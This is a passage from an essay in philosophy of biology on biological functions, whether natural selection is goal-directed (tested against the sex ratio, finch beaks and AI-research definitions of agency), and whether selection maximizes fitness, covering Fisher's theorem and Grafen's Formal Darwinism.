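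This generality has drawbacks. Cummins must allow parts to have functions that contribute to disease or death as well as to health. And if a hole in a heart prevents it from circulating enough blood, the heart lacks that function, rather than having it and failing to perform it. Cummins accepts this, but most doctors would probably find it strange.

Organizational accounts stay closer to Kant's tree. They say that a part has a function if it helps maintain the organism and the organism in turn maintains the part. The heart, for example, pumps blood round the body, and the blood brings oxygen to the heart's own cells. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* traces this approach to Kant's idea that an organism organizes itself, and contrasts that idea with the focus on design in selected-effects accounts. Organizational accounts have difficulty with reproduction, because what a parent hands on to its offspring,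 such as an egg or a sperm, doesn't maintain the parent. Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez argued in 2016 that organizational accounts can cover these cases only by counting several generations as one system, and that they then have the same structure as Wright's account.

Many philosophers think that biology needs more than one notion of function. A physiologist can use Cummins's notion and an evolutionary biologist can use the selected-effects notion, and both can truly say that the heart is for pumping. But only the evolutionary biologist is also saying why hearts exist. Anyone who argues from "X does Y for the organism" to "evolution produced X for Y" has switched from the first notion to the second and needs historical evidence to justify the switch.

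Christie and colleagues (2022) object that selected-effects accounts rely on cases that are too simple. Often a trait is useful when rare and harmful when common, or it changes the environment that selects it. For example, suppose some birds steal food that others have found, and a thief leaves 1.2 − 0.4*p* offspring for every one that an honest bird leaves, where *p* is the share of thieves in the population. When thieves make up 10% of the population, each leaves 1.16. At 50% the two kinds do equally well, and at 80% a thief leaves only 0.88. So it isn't quite right to say that thieves exist because stealing brings in food and so raises fitness, since whether it raises fitness depends on how many other birds steal.

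Okasha replied in the same year that the problem may be less serious if populations usually settle at a stable equilibrium. The population in the example does, because stealing is advantageous when thieves are below 50%, so they increase, and stops being advantageous above 50%, so they decrease. Stealing persists because it is advantageous whenever thieves become scarce, which is recognizably an explanation of stealing by its effects.

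Justin Garson replied, also in 2022, that Christie and colleagues have mistaken what functions are supposed to explain. For two thousand years people have asked what the parts of living things are for, and the answer often has to mention a recent or partial contribution to fitness, even if the full story is more complicated. This seems right for hearts, since good circulation helps an animal whether or not its neighbours have it too. "Stealing is for getting food" can also be literally true of the birds, but it would be wrong to infer that selection would favour more stealing in any population where thieves already outnumbered the rest.

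## Testing whether natural selection is itself goal-directed

A homing torpedo has no mind, but it is directed at its target in a fairly clear sense, because it turns back toward the target if something pushes it off course. Natural selection might be goal-directed in the same sense, even though a population contains no program like the one that guides a migrating bird. Engineers, philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several criteria for goal-directedness that don't require a mind. Most of them were thinking of machines and animals, so we usually have to apply their definitions to selection ourselves.

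It also helps to apply each criterion for goal-directedness to a ball released at the lip of a bowl. Wherever the ball starts, it rolls about and comes to rest at the bottom. If the ball meets a criterion, we learn little from finding that natural selection meets it too.

### The equal sex ratio

The best candidate for a goal of selection is the 1:1 ratio of males to females in many animals, which the geneticist R. A. Fisher explained in 1930. Suppose a population of 70 females and 30 males has 210 offspring. Each offspring has one mother and one father, so females average 3 offspring and males average 7. If the next generation has about the same sex ratio, a mother of three sons can expect 21 grandchildren, about 2.33 times the 9 that a mother of three daughters can expect. Genes that make parents more likely to have sons therefore spread, and males become less rare.

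In general, if females make up a share *f* of the population, a son is worth *f*/(1 − *f*) daughters. At 50%, neither sex has an advantage. At 40%, a son is worth only 0.67 daughters, so the share of females rises back towards 50%. *Fisher vs. the Worms* (Van Goor, Shakes and Haag, 2021) points out that the argument applies to large populations that mate at random, and that selection can favour skewed ratios in small, inbred ones.

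Conover and Van Voorhees (1990), in *Evolution of a Balanced Sex Ratio by Frequency-Dependent Selection in a Fish*, observed this in the Atlantic silverside, a fish in which both genes and water temperature affect a larva's sex. They kept five populations for five to six years at constant temperatures that made the sex ratio highly skewed at first. Silversides usually live for about a year, so this was roughly five to six generations. The rarer sex became more common until the ratio was balanced.

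In *The effect of intrasexual fitness differences on genotype frequency stability*, Basolo (2001) points out that Conover and Van Voorhees didn't check whether sons and daughters take equal resources to produce. This matters because Fisher's argument predicts that parents will invest equally in the two sexes. If a daughter takes twice the resources of a son, we should expect two sons for every daughter. The researchers in a similar 1998 study of fruit flies didn't check this either. Basolo did check it for the southern platyfish and found no difference. Her populations with skewed sex ratios also moved towards equal numbers of males and females, along paths that her computer simulations had predicted.

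Basolo's 2001 experiment shows that selection holds the sex ratio steady even as the genotypes behind it change. Platyfish have three sex factors, W, X and Y. Fish with XX, WX or WY are female, while those with XY or YY are male, so many different mixes of genotypes give the same sex ratio. Basolo started two populations of 104 fish with equal numbers of males and females. After 28 weeks, 47% of the fish in one population and 49% in the other were male, which is not significantly different from half. But XX females had risen from 4% to 14% in both, probably because they mature earlier.

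Even "an equal sex ratio" doesn't quite describe the end state. If half of all young males die after their parents have finished caring for them, adult females will outnumber adult males by two to one, but selection won't restore equal numbers. Each surviving male has, on average, twice as many offspring as each adult female. This exactly makes up for the deaths, so a newborn son can still be expected to produce as many offspring as a newborn daughter.

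### Negative feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, gave one of the earliest definitions of goal-directed behaviour that fit torpedoes as well as animals. They call behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the thing reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to some other object or event. They reserve "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, where the thing's distance from the goal at any moment determines what it does next. A clock is not purposeful, because its hands are not moving towards any particular final condition. A frog striking at a fly is purposeful but not teleological, because the strike is too quick for the frog to correct.

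The error in a population's sex ratio, meaning its distance from equality, controls the selection on that ratio. A son is worth 9 daughters when 90% of the population is female, 2.33 at 70%, 1.5 at 60% and 1 at equality, so selection weakens as the ratio approaches equality. Nothing has to compare the present ratio with a stored target. Equality fits Rosenblueth and colleagues' definition of a goal less well, because the definition requires a relation to another object and equality is a relation among the population's own members. If we count equality as a goal anyway, the silverside populations behaved teleologically in their sense.

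The ball doesn't qualify as purposeful, but only because Rosenblueth and colleagues also restrict purpose to active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy for what it does. The ball depends on gravity. Without this restriction it would qualify, because the force that returns it depends on how far up the side it is. The restriction also rules out a bird's soaring flight, which they class as passive, even when the bird is soaring towards its nest.

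### Persistence, plasticity and independent controls

The philosophers Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel developed this approach further. Roughly, they held that a goal-directed system can reach its goal from different starting points or by different routes (plasticity) and corrects for disturbances along the way (persistence).

Both are claims about what a system would do under other conditions. Tugby (2024) sees close parallels with attempts to define dispositions, such as fragility, in the same way. Those attempts have difficulty with a glass wrapped in foam, which is still fragile although it wouldn't break if dropped. A population without heritable variation in its sex ratio presents a similar problem, because it wouldn't return to an equal ratio even though the rarer sex would still have an advantage.

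The silversides pass both tests, but so does the ball in the bowl. To exclude the ball, Nagel also required the variables controlling the outcome to be independent, meaning that at any given moment each could have any value, within limits, whatever the values of the others. When somebody opens a window in a heated room, for example, the boiler could be running at any level, and it makes up for the lost heat only because a thermostat connects it to the temperature. The ball's position fixes the force on it, so there are no separate variables to coordinate.

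Selection can meet Nagel's requirement. Water temperature and the fish's genes both affect the silversides' sex ratio, and a population with any mixture of genes could live at any temperature. Over the generations, the genes come to compensate for the temperature. But the result depends on which variables we choose. If we choose the sex ratio and the value of a son, selection looks like the ball, because the sex ratio determines the value of a son. In a population that is 70% female, a son is worth 2.33 daughters.

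The biologist Daniel McShea raises a more basic difficulty. Nagel's favourite example, the speed governor of an engine, obeys the laws of nature just as strictly as the ball does, and McShea doubts that there is any principled way to count one as goal-directed and not the other.

### Fields

McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock instead claim that goal-directedness comes in degrees and that the ball has a little of it. According to their field theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, goal-directed things are embedded in larger "fields" that direct what they do without determining it. A sea turtle, for instance, uses the earth's magnetic field to find the beach where it hatched. A field must be physical, extend over an area, and stay stable for a long time compared with the changes it guides. McShea and Babcock claim that every goal-directed system we know of happens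 to be built this way, but they don't offer this as a definition.

McShea himself applies the theory to natural selection and concludes that selection is goal-directed. He treats the lineage as the thing that changes and its ecology as the field. His example is the white-throated rail. Rails flew from Madagascar to the island of Aldabra, which probably had no predators, and their descendants lost the ability to fly. Rising seas then covered the island, and the flightless birds died out. When the island re-emerged, rails from Madagascar colonized it again, and their descendants also became flightless.

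This works better for the rail than for the sex ratio, which is the clearest case of feedback in evolution but a doubtful case of guidance by a field. Sons are valuable because males are currently scarce, and that scarcity disappears as the population responds to it, whereas a field is supposed to outlast the changes it guides. McShea also excludes trends that follow purely from mathematics, and Fisher's argument depends heavily on the arithmetic of every offspring having one mother and one father.

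Field theory also treats trends that selection didn't cause as goal-directed. Mutations in the virus that causes Covid-19 introduce the RNA letter U more often than chance would, so U becomes more common until selection against the faulty copies balances the bias. McShea regards this trend as goal-directed. Anyone who uses field theory to argue that evolution aims at fitness therefore has to accept that mutation also has aims, which may conflict with fitness.

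In *Living systems are targeted*, García-Valdecasas (2025) objects that the theory counts too many physical processes as teleological. He separates "terminal" processes, which follow the tendency towards greater entropy, from "targeted" ones, which use that tendency to stay away from equilibrium. Organisms are targeted, and they generate some of their own guidance. The ball is presumably terminal, since it loses energy until it stops.

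If we extend this distinction to selection, the fish are targeted, but the population isn't clearly doing anything to keep itself going. Selection can even destroy a population. If nothing stopped the fruit fly's sperm-killing X chromosome, it could spread until no males were left.

### When the end moves

The sex ratio is unusual because its end state stays the same for so long. Beak size in the medium ground finch is more typical. On the Galápagos island of Daphne Major, a drought in 1977 left mostly large, hard seeds, and finches with deep beaks survived better. After the heavy rains of 1982–83, small seeds became plentiful, and the biologists Lisle Gibbs and Peter Grant reported in 1987 that selection had reversed and was now favouring smaller birds. In each period, selection favoured the birds that coped best with the seeds available, rather than returning the finches to any particular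 beak size.

A torpedo's target may also move, so this doesn't settle the matter. But we can find the ship without tracking the torpedo. Sometimes we can also identify the target of selection on finch beaks independently, by measuring which beaks crack which seeds and using that to predict how beaks will change. While the seeds stay the same, selection on beaks can then be persistent and plastic in the same way as selection on the sex ratio.

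Over longer periods, the only constant target is "whatever leaves more offspring under the conditions of the time". If that means whatever selection favours, selection could never miss it, so calling it a goal doesn't explain anything.

### Definitions from AI research

Researchers have tried to define precisely what it means for an AI system to have goals. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and keeps moving towards the same target despite perturbations. His definition doesn't require a separate optimizer that acts on the rest of the system.

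The platyfish fit this definition well. In Basolo's simulations, equal sex ratios are stable at infinitely many combinations of W, X and Y. These combinations form the target set, and populations that start with skewed ratios move towards it. Some populations outside the set also have equal numbers of males and females, but they become skewed before they settle at equality. The finches don't meet Flint's definition over decades because their target changes. But Flint also counts a ball rolling around in a valley as an optimizing system.

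*Agents and Devices* (Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing the same behaviour. A "device" description specifies directly how inputs lead to outputs, while an "agent" description specifies what function the system optimizes. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent. Suppose we think the two descriptions are equally likely beforehand, and the device description makes the observed changes in a population's sex ratio four times as probable as the agent description does. The probability that the population is an agent is then 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.

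Those numbers are only an illustration, but the device description should predict better here than the goal description. Fisher's rule, combined with the heritability of the sex ratio, predicts roughly how much the ratio will change each generation, while "the population wants equal numbers" predicts only the direction. The ball fails the test for the same reason, since the laws of motion describe its path so well.

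*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, or way of acting, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. If raising a son began to take twice as much of the parents' resources, a population would evolve to produce fewer sons. The population therefore meets the definition if we treat all of it, over many generations, as the system and its mix of sons and daughters as the policy. The finches meet it too, because a change in the effects of having a deep beak changed which beaks were common.

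The ball, by contrast, will still roll downhill if we cut a hole in the bottom of the bowl, and what happens to it afterwards makes no difference to how it moves. This criterion comes closest to distinguishing selection from the ball, since variants spread because of their effects. But a population adapts only after some of its members have experienced the new effects, whereas a person could change plans after merely hearing about them.

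Matt MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose measuring goal-directedness with a score instead of a yes or no. They consider policies that pursue a given goal with varying reliability but are otherwise as random as possible, and find the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. The score is how much better this policy predicts the behaviour than uniform guessing does. For a single choice among *n* options, the score is the average of log *q* − log(1/*n*), where *q* is the probability that the best-fitting policy gives to the option the system takes.

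To apply this measure to selection, we can treat each generation as a choice between moving towards equality and moving away. If a population moves towards equality in 9 generations out of 10, the best-fitting policy gives that move a probability of 0.9, and the score is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits out of a possible 1. A ball that always rolls towards the bottom scores the full 1 bit, because the score measures how well a goal predicts behaviour, and a simple physical law can make behaviour perfectly predictable.

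In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025) measure how fully a model uses its capabilities to pursue the goal it has been given. This separates being able to do something from trying to do it. It is hard to see how natural selection could get any score on this measure, high or low, because selection has no abilities that it might fail to use.

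### Whether evolution learns

Some researchers claim that evolution literally learns, partly because the formula for the spread of an allele has the same form as Bayes' rule. The allele's share *p* corresponds to the prior probability of a hypothesis, and its fitness *W* to the probability of the evidence given that hypothesis. But the sperm-killing X chromosome spreads without predicting anything, unlike a hypothesis, which becomes more probable under Bayes' rule by predicting the evidence.

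Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry have a better argument in *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016). Genes regulate one another during development, and selection can alter the strength of these connections. Suppose animals in a lineage have repeatedly done well when their front and hind legs were both long or both short. Selection can then strengthen the connections that make the legs vary together, much as learning strengthens the connections between brain cells that are active at the same time. Later mutations will more often produce matching legs, including at lengths the lineage has never had.

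This could be literally true, and biologists can test it by looking at which variants a population produces. But it would help only if new environments resembled old ones. It also wouldn't give selection a goal, because a process can store information about the past without being directed at anything in the future.

In *Toward a theory of evolution as multilevel learning* (2022), Vitaly Vanchurin and colleagues extend the idea to physical systems in general. They assume as a basic principle that any evolving system has a loss function that it minimizes, so this principle can't also be evidence that populations minimize something. To provide evidence, they would have to identify the minimized quantity in a case like the finches', measure it independently, and show that it fell both when beaks were getting bigger and when they were getting smaller.

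Even if we treat evolution as learning, it is a limited kind. In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant models it as learning from overall performance alone, like a student who sees the total mark on each exam but not which answers were wrong. He proved that such a process cannot learn some rules that a learner who sees individual examples can. One such rule tests whether the number of switches turned on in some unknown group is odd or even.

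### Which criteria selection meets

McShea's verdict on selection is his own, as are McShea's and Flint's verdicts on the ball. The other verdicts come from applying the definitions.

| Criterion | Selection on the sex ratio | Selection on beaks as the seeds change | Ball in a bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feedback | Yes, if equality can be a goal | Only while the seeds stay the same | No, because it is passive |
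| Persistence and plasticity | Yes | Only while the seeds stay the same | Yes |
| The same, with independent controls | Yes, for some choices of variables | Only while the seeds stay the same | No |
| Guidance by a field | Doubtful | Yes, while the field is stable | Yes, slightly |
| Flint's optimizing system | Yes | No | Yes |
| Better described as an agent than as a device | Probably not | Probably not | No |
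| Adapts when its effects change | Yes, over generations | Yes, over generations | No |
| MacDermott's score | Above chance | Depends on the goal proposed | Maximum |

Selection on the sex ratio can therefore be literally goal-directed in a thin sense, and it meets some criteria that the ball does not. But its end state is equal investment in sons and daughters, and calling it "fitness" would be a mistake. As Why Evolution Is True's *Another case of individual selection trumping group selection* (2013) explains, a population with more females than males could grow faster. The 70 females in the example had 210 offspring. If selection shifts the population to 50 females and 50 males, and each female still has three offspring, they will have only 150.

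## Testing whether natural selection maximizes anything

Natural selection doesn't always maximize a population's output, as the sex ratio shows, but it might maximize something else. Ecologists often assume that it maximizes some measure of fitness, and use this assumption to predict, say, how many eggs a bird will lay. Most population geneticists, who study how gene frequencies change, doubt that the assumption has any general justification.

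Part of the trouble is that "selection maximizes fitness" can mean several things. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (2016), separates claims about a population's mean fitness from claims about each organism's own fitness. He also separates claims about where populations stop from claims about which way they move. This gives four claims:

| | Where the population stops | Which way it moves |
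|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness | A population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if its mean fitness is at a maximum | Selection reliably pushes mean fitness upwards |
| Each organism's own fitness | A population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every organism has the fittest form or behaviour available to it | Selection reliably pushes the population towards that state |

*Fitness Maximization* (Birch, 2017) argues that none of these claims entails any of the others. For example, evidence that a population's mean fitness is rising doesn't show that mean fitness will reach a maximum, or that any individual is doing as well as it could.

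### One gene with constant fitnesses

Both claims about mean fitness are true in a simple model. Animals mate at random and carry two copies of a gene, which has the alleles A and B. The three genotypes (AA, AB and BB) differ only in their chances of surviving to breed, and these chances never change. If *p* is the share of A, newborns are AA, AB and BB in the proportions *p*², 2*p*(1 − *p*) and (1 − *p*)². Their mean fitness is therefore

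*W̄* = *p*²*W*_AA + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*W*_AB + (1 − *p*)²*W*_BB

A copy of A has a chance *p* of sharing an animal with another A and a chance 1 − *p* of sharing it with a B. The average fitness of A is therefore *W*_A = *pW*_AA + (1 − *p*)*W*_AB, and that of B is *W*_B = *pW*_AB + (1 − *p*)*W*_BB. After selection, the share of A is *pW*_A/*W̄*. Since *W̄* = *pW*_A + (1 − *p*)*W*_B, the change in *p* is

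Δ*p* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*W*_A − *W*_B)/*W̄*

Differentiating *W̄* with respect to *p* gives a slope of 2(*W*_A − *W*_B), so we can rewrite the change as

Δ*p* = [*p*(1 − *p*)/(2*W̄*)] × d*W̄*/d*p*

The part in square brackets is never negative, so A becomes more common if an increase in A would raise mean fitness, and less common if an increase would lower it.

Suppose the fitnesses of AA, AB and BB are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, and *p* is 0.1. Mean fitness is 0.01 × 1.0 + 0.18 × 0.9 + 0.81 × 0.8, or 0.820, and its slope with respect to *p* is 0.2. So *p* rises by 0.09 × 0.2/(2 × 0.820), or about 0.011. In the next generation, *p* is 0.111 and mean fitness is 0.822. Over many generations, A approaches 100% and mean fitness approaches 1.0, the highest possible value in this model.

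The formula gives only the direction of change, so a large enough step might overshoot a maximum and land lower. Mathematical work published in 1959 showed that this doesn't happen in the model. But as Birch explains, the result no longer holds in general if we drop any of its assumptions, such as random mating or constant fitnesses.

### How selection can lower mean fitness

Fitness isn't constant if it depends on what other animals do. Suppose animals meet in pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each can cooperate or defect. Two cooperators leave 3 offspring each, and two defectors leave 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector leaves 5 and the cooperator leaves none. Each animal reproduces asexually, and its offspring behave the same way it did.

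If cooperators make up a share *x* of the population and animals meet at random, a cooperator leaves 3*x* offspring on average. A defector leaves 5*x* + (1 − *x*), or 1 + 4*x*. Mean fitness is therefore

*x*(3*x*) + (1 − *x*)(1 + 4*x*) = 1 + 3*x* − *x*²

Defectors always leave more offspring than cooperators, so *x* falls. The mean is higher when there are more cooperators, so it falls too. In a population with 99% cooperators, the mean is 2.99. Ten generations later, only 25% cooperate and the mean is 1.70. It eventually falls to 1. Selection alone is changing this population, and it lowers the mean because defectors spread whenever they leave more offspring than cooperators, even if they reduce the cooperators' offspring by more than they increase their own.

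Once everyone defects, each animal is doing as well as it can given what the others do, since a lone cooperator would leave no offspring. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. In this sense, individuals can maximize their own fitness while the population's mean fitness is as low as possible.

Selection can also bring a population to a point where its members have the worst available trait. If all the finches in a population have medium beaks and compete for medium seeds, for example, birds with slightly larger or smaller beaks might do better than the rest because they could eat seeds that the others leave. Birch reports models in which selection first leads a population to such a point and then splits it into groups that evolve in different directions.

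Mean fitness can fall even if the fitness of every genotype stays the same, because sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes. In 1964, the statistician P. A. P. Moran built a model with two genes in which mean fitness decreases and the population reaches an equilibrium far from any maximum.

A simpler example shows how the decrease can happen. Suppose one gene makes an animal's front legs long or short, and another does the same for its hind legs. Each animal carries one copy of each gene, inherited at random from either parent. Fitness is 1 if all the legs are long, 0.9 if they are all short, and 0.5 if the front and hind legs differ in length.

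If half the animals have long legs and half have short legs, mean fitness is 0.95. More of the long-legged animals survive to breed, so the alleles for long legs rise from 50% to about 53%. But about half of all matings are between long-legged and short-legged animals, and half the offspring of these matings have legs that don't match, so mean fitness drops to 0.84 in the next generation. It falls to 0.80 over the following two generations, then starts to recover as long legs replace short ones. In Moran's model, the population instead settles below the maximum mean fitness.

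### Maximum mean fitness without the best individuals

Sickle-cell anaemia shows that the claims about individuals can fail where the claims about mean fitness hold. Where malaria is common, people with one copy of the sickle-cell allele have some protection from it. People with no copy lack this protection, and people with two copies have sickle-cell anaemia. Suppose fitness is 0.9 for people with no copies, 1 for people with one copy and 0.2 for people with two.

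Selection then holds the sickle-cell allele at about 11%, which gives the highest mean fitness possible under random mating, 0.911. But only 20% of newborns have the best genotype. About 79% have no copy of the allele, and just over 1% have two copies.

If everyone had exactly one copy of the allele, mean fitness would be 1, but half of the next generation would have either no copies or two, and mean fitness would fall to 0.775. Selection can't give everyone the best genotype, because people who have it don't reliably pass it on.

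### Fisher's fundamental theorem

R. A. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection seems to contradict some of these examples. Fisher wrote in 1930 that the rate of increase in a population's fitness equals its genetic variance in fitness. Since a variance can't be negative, many biologists took this to mean that selection can't lower mean fitness. But in 1941 Fisher published an example in which mean fitness decreases.

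The kind of variance matters here. Suppose we plot the fitness of AA, AB and BB against the number of copies of A they carry, then draw the best-fitting straight line, weighting each genotype by its frequency. The line's slope is the average effect on fitness of replacing one B with an A. The additive genetic variance is the variance in the fitnesses that the line predicts. In the sickle-cell example, the line is flat at equilibrium, so this variance is zero even though people's fitnesses range from 0.2 to 1.

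In 1972, the population geneticist George Price argued that Fisher's theorem describes only part of the change in mean fitness, and Warren Ewens brought this reading to wider attention in 1989. It takes the gene frequencies of the next generation but keeps the average effects of this one. The theorem tells us how much mean fitness would change in that case. For generations that don't overlap, it is

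Δ_F*W̄* = σ²_A/*W̄*

where Δ_F*W̄* is the partial change and σ²_A is the additive genetic variance in fitness. In the example with fitnesses of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, σ²_A is 0.0018 and *W̄* is 0.820, so the partial change is 0.0022. This is the whole change, because replacing a B with an A always adds 0.1.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the partial change and the total change have opposite signs. When half the animals cooperate, cooperators leave 1.5 offspring on average and defectors leave 3, so the mean is 2.25. The share of cooperators then falls to a third. If the two types still left 1.5 and 3 offspring, the mean would rise by 0.25 to 2.5, exactly as the theorem implies. But everyone now meets more defectors, which lowers the mean by 0.61, so it actually falls from 2.25 to 1.89.

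So the theorem doesn't imply that mean fitness will rise, predict where a population will stop, or show that organisms maximize anything. According to Veit, the biologist Andy Gardner claimed in a 2019 review of Okasha's book that the theorem identifies the organism as an agent whose agenda is to maximize its fitness. Okasha replied that Gardner was reading his own agenda into Fisher. Okasha's position is more convincing, because the theorem doesn't compare what an organism does with the alternatives open to it.

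### Whether the partial change is selection's contribution

The theorem would still matter to the question of goals if the partial change were the part that selection causes. Selection would then always push mean fitness up, even if something else often pushed it down by more.

The biologist Alan Grafen defends this view in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2018). He uses a population that is 20% AA, 40% AB and 40% BB, with fitnesses of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9. Mean fitness rises by 0.0074 in one generation if the members mate at random, and by 0.0220 if they fertilize themselves. But the partial change is 0.0114 in both cases. This makes sense if it measures selection, since each individual has the same number of offspring either way.

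The difference comes from how mating sorts the alleles into pairs. Grafen shows this by treating the same numbers as heights in a population where everyone is equally fit. Random mating would then lower the mean height by 0.004, and self-fertilization would raise it by 0.010, without any selection. He is surely right that we shouldn't credit selection with such changes.

The prisoner's dilemma is more difficult for his view. Grafen excludes changes in the fitnesses themselves because they happen after selection has acted, and selection has no foresight. Birch objects that selection often causes these changes by altering gene frequencies. In the example, each animal meets more defectors because selection has made them more common. If we want to know what selection does to mean fitness, it seems arbitrary to count the rise of 0.25 and leave out the fall of 0.61, since anyone counting offspring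 would observe only the net fall.

Okasha suggested a possible compromise in 2008, that the partial change is what selection would cause in a constant environment. Birch replies that "environment" would then have to include the frequencies of the genes, which selection changes whenever it acts. The claim would amount to saying that selection raises mean fitness except when something about the genes or their interactions prevents it. Ewens has proposed a more modest interpretation, in which the partial change is the part of the change we can calculate without knowing who mates with whom.

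A further problem is that mean fitness can stay about the same even while one allele is replacing another. Food and space often keep a population at roughly the same size, so on average each individual only replaces itself. *Defining fitness in an uncertain world* (2017) describes how Fisher tried to explain why mean fitness stays level with a model in which the environment keeps deteriorating. In Grafen's simulations with a fixed population size, selection contributes positively to mean fitness in every generation, and crowding exactly cancels that contribution.

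Price complained that Fisher's "fitness" was a shifting standard, which could always be increasing and yet stay close to zero, the value on Fisher's scale for a population that is neither growing nor shrinking. Grafen thinks the standard should shift, because what counts as good design changes whenever a new competitor or disease arrives. That is a reasonable answer for biologists, but it weakens the comparison with an optimizer. If the standard changes every generation, a long series of improvements needn't add up to an improvement by any one standard.

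Grafen himself thinks the theorem supports the claim that selection improves fitness, but that we need further arguments to show that organisms act as if they were maximizing it. Okasha's chapter *Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem* also finds that the theorem makes selection an optimizing process only in a weak sense.

More recent results haven't turned the theorem into a law of rising fitness. Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, models the total change in mean fitness by adding terms for mutation and for stabilizing selection, which favours intermediate values of a trait. The fundamental theorem itself covers only directional selection, which pushes a trait in one direction. Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, proves a modified theorem that holds even when fitness depends on the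 rest of the population. It relates the variance in fitness to how fast the mix of types in a population changes. The modified theorem therefore holds in the prisoner's dilemma, but a population can change quickly without getting fitter.

### Grafen's Formal Darwinism

In his larger project, Formal Darwinism, Grafen tries to give a mathematical basis to what Okasha calls type 1 agential thinking, in which we treat an individual organism as if it were trying to maximize its fitness. Grafen argues in *The formal darwinism project in outline* (2014) that biologists who talk about fitness maximization don't mean that some quantity always rises as a population evolves. If so, we can't refute them just by finding populations whose mean fitness falls.

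One half of the project describes changes in gene frequencies. Each individual *i* gets a score *p*_i, which its offspring inherit by averaging what they receive from their parents. The score could be the share of the individual's copies of a gene that are A, for instance. If *w*_i is the number of offspring it has and inheritance is unbiased, the average score changes by

Δ*p̄* = Cov(*w*_i, *p*_i)/*w̄*

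This is a simple form of the Price equation. The covariance is positive if individuals with high scores tend to have more offspring. Suppose half of a population of asexual cacti have 1 cm spines and two offspring each, and the other half have 2 cm spines and four offspring each. If we give them scores of 0 and 1, the covariance is 0.5 and the mean number of offspring is 3. The share of cacti with 2 cm spines therefore rises by 0.17, from 50% to 67%.

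The other half of the project comes from economics. An optimization program consists of a set *X* of available options and a quantity *m* to maximize:

maximize *m*(*x*), for *x* in *X*

For the cacti, *X* might contain spine lengths of 1, 2 and 3 cm. In Grafen's basic version, *m* is an individual's expected number of offspring relative to the population's mean. If 2 cm spines would give a cactus the most expected offspring, 2 cm is the solution.

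Grafen connects the two halves with two technical terms. There is "scope for selection" if the average of some possible score should change in the next generation. There is "potential for positive selection" if *X* contains an option that selection would favour if it were present. He then proves four links between them:

| Link | If | Then | In the cacti |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every individual has the best option | There is no scope for selection and no potential for positive selection | All have 2 cm spines |
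| 2 | All individuals fall short of the best option, and equally so | There is no scope for selection, but there is potential for positive selection | All have 1 cm spines |
| 3 | Individuals differ in how well they do | There is scope for selection, and every gene frequency changes by its covariance with relative fitness | Some have 1 cm spines and some 2 cm |
| 4 | There is no scope for selection and no potential for positive selection | Every individual has the best option | All must have 2 cm spines |

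The proofs assume that there is no mutation and that each copy of a gene has an equal chance of getting into an egg or a sperm. They also assume that all individuals face the same problem, so that if two cacti swapped spines, they would swap their expected numbers of offspring too. Grafen's 2002 version further assumes that an individual's fitness doesn't depend on what others do.

In 2006, Grafen extended the links to social behaviour by using inclusive fitness as the quantity to maximize. His project is therefore the most direct theoretical support for the claim that animals, including humans, behave as if trying to maximize their inclusive fitness. But the extension still excluded cases in which fitness depends on how common a trait is. Birch describes a suggestion by Gardner and John Welch to treat the current mix of traits as part of the shared environment. We can then say which option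 is best at the moment, though a different one may be best a generation later.

### Objections to the links

In 2014, the journal *Biology and Philosophy* published an issue on Formal Darwinism. The main objections in it would stand even if Grafen's proofs are correct. Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, argue that Grafen's links between selection and optimality don't support two assumptions ecologists make: that organisms have a wide range of variants for selection to act on, and that the genetic system lets the best variant take over. The links would hold even if both assumptions were false.

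For example, if developmental constraints limited cacti to spines of 1.0 or 1.1 cm, *X* would contain only those two options. A cactus with 1.1 cm spines might then have the best option available, though 2 cm spines would protect it far better. The links also hold in the sickle-cell case, in which selection never gives most people the best genotype. Grafen calls such cases exceptional, but Okasha and Paternotte ask how he knows, since genes often interact in their effects on fitness. They find it plausible that such cases are rare, because research that assumes fitness maximization has been successful. But then that success would justify the assumption, and the links would add nothing to the justification.

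Birch adds that having neither scope for selection nor potential for positive selection isn't the same as being at a stable equilibrium. The sickle-cell population is at a stable equilibrium, but it has scope for selection in Grafen's sense, which covers possible genes as well as actual ones, including one that would protect all its carriers from malaria without causing anaemia. Conversely, if everyone had one copy of the sickle-cell allele, nobody would be fitter than anyone else, so there would be no scope for selection, yet the population would change drastically in the next generation.

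The links also don't show that populations move towards the best option. Some lizards and bacteria have three types that compete as in rock-paper-scissors, where each type can displace one of the others. One type spreads, then the type that beats it, and so on in a circle. The links hold at each step, but the population never gets closer to an optimum. *Inclusive Fitness as a Criterion for Improvement* (Birch, 2019) distinguishes using fitness to predict which genes will spread from using it as a criterion for improvement. In rock-paper-scissors, we can use fitness to predict which type will spread next, but that doesn't make each new winner an improvement on the last.

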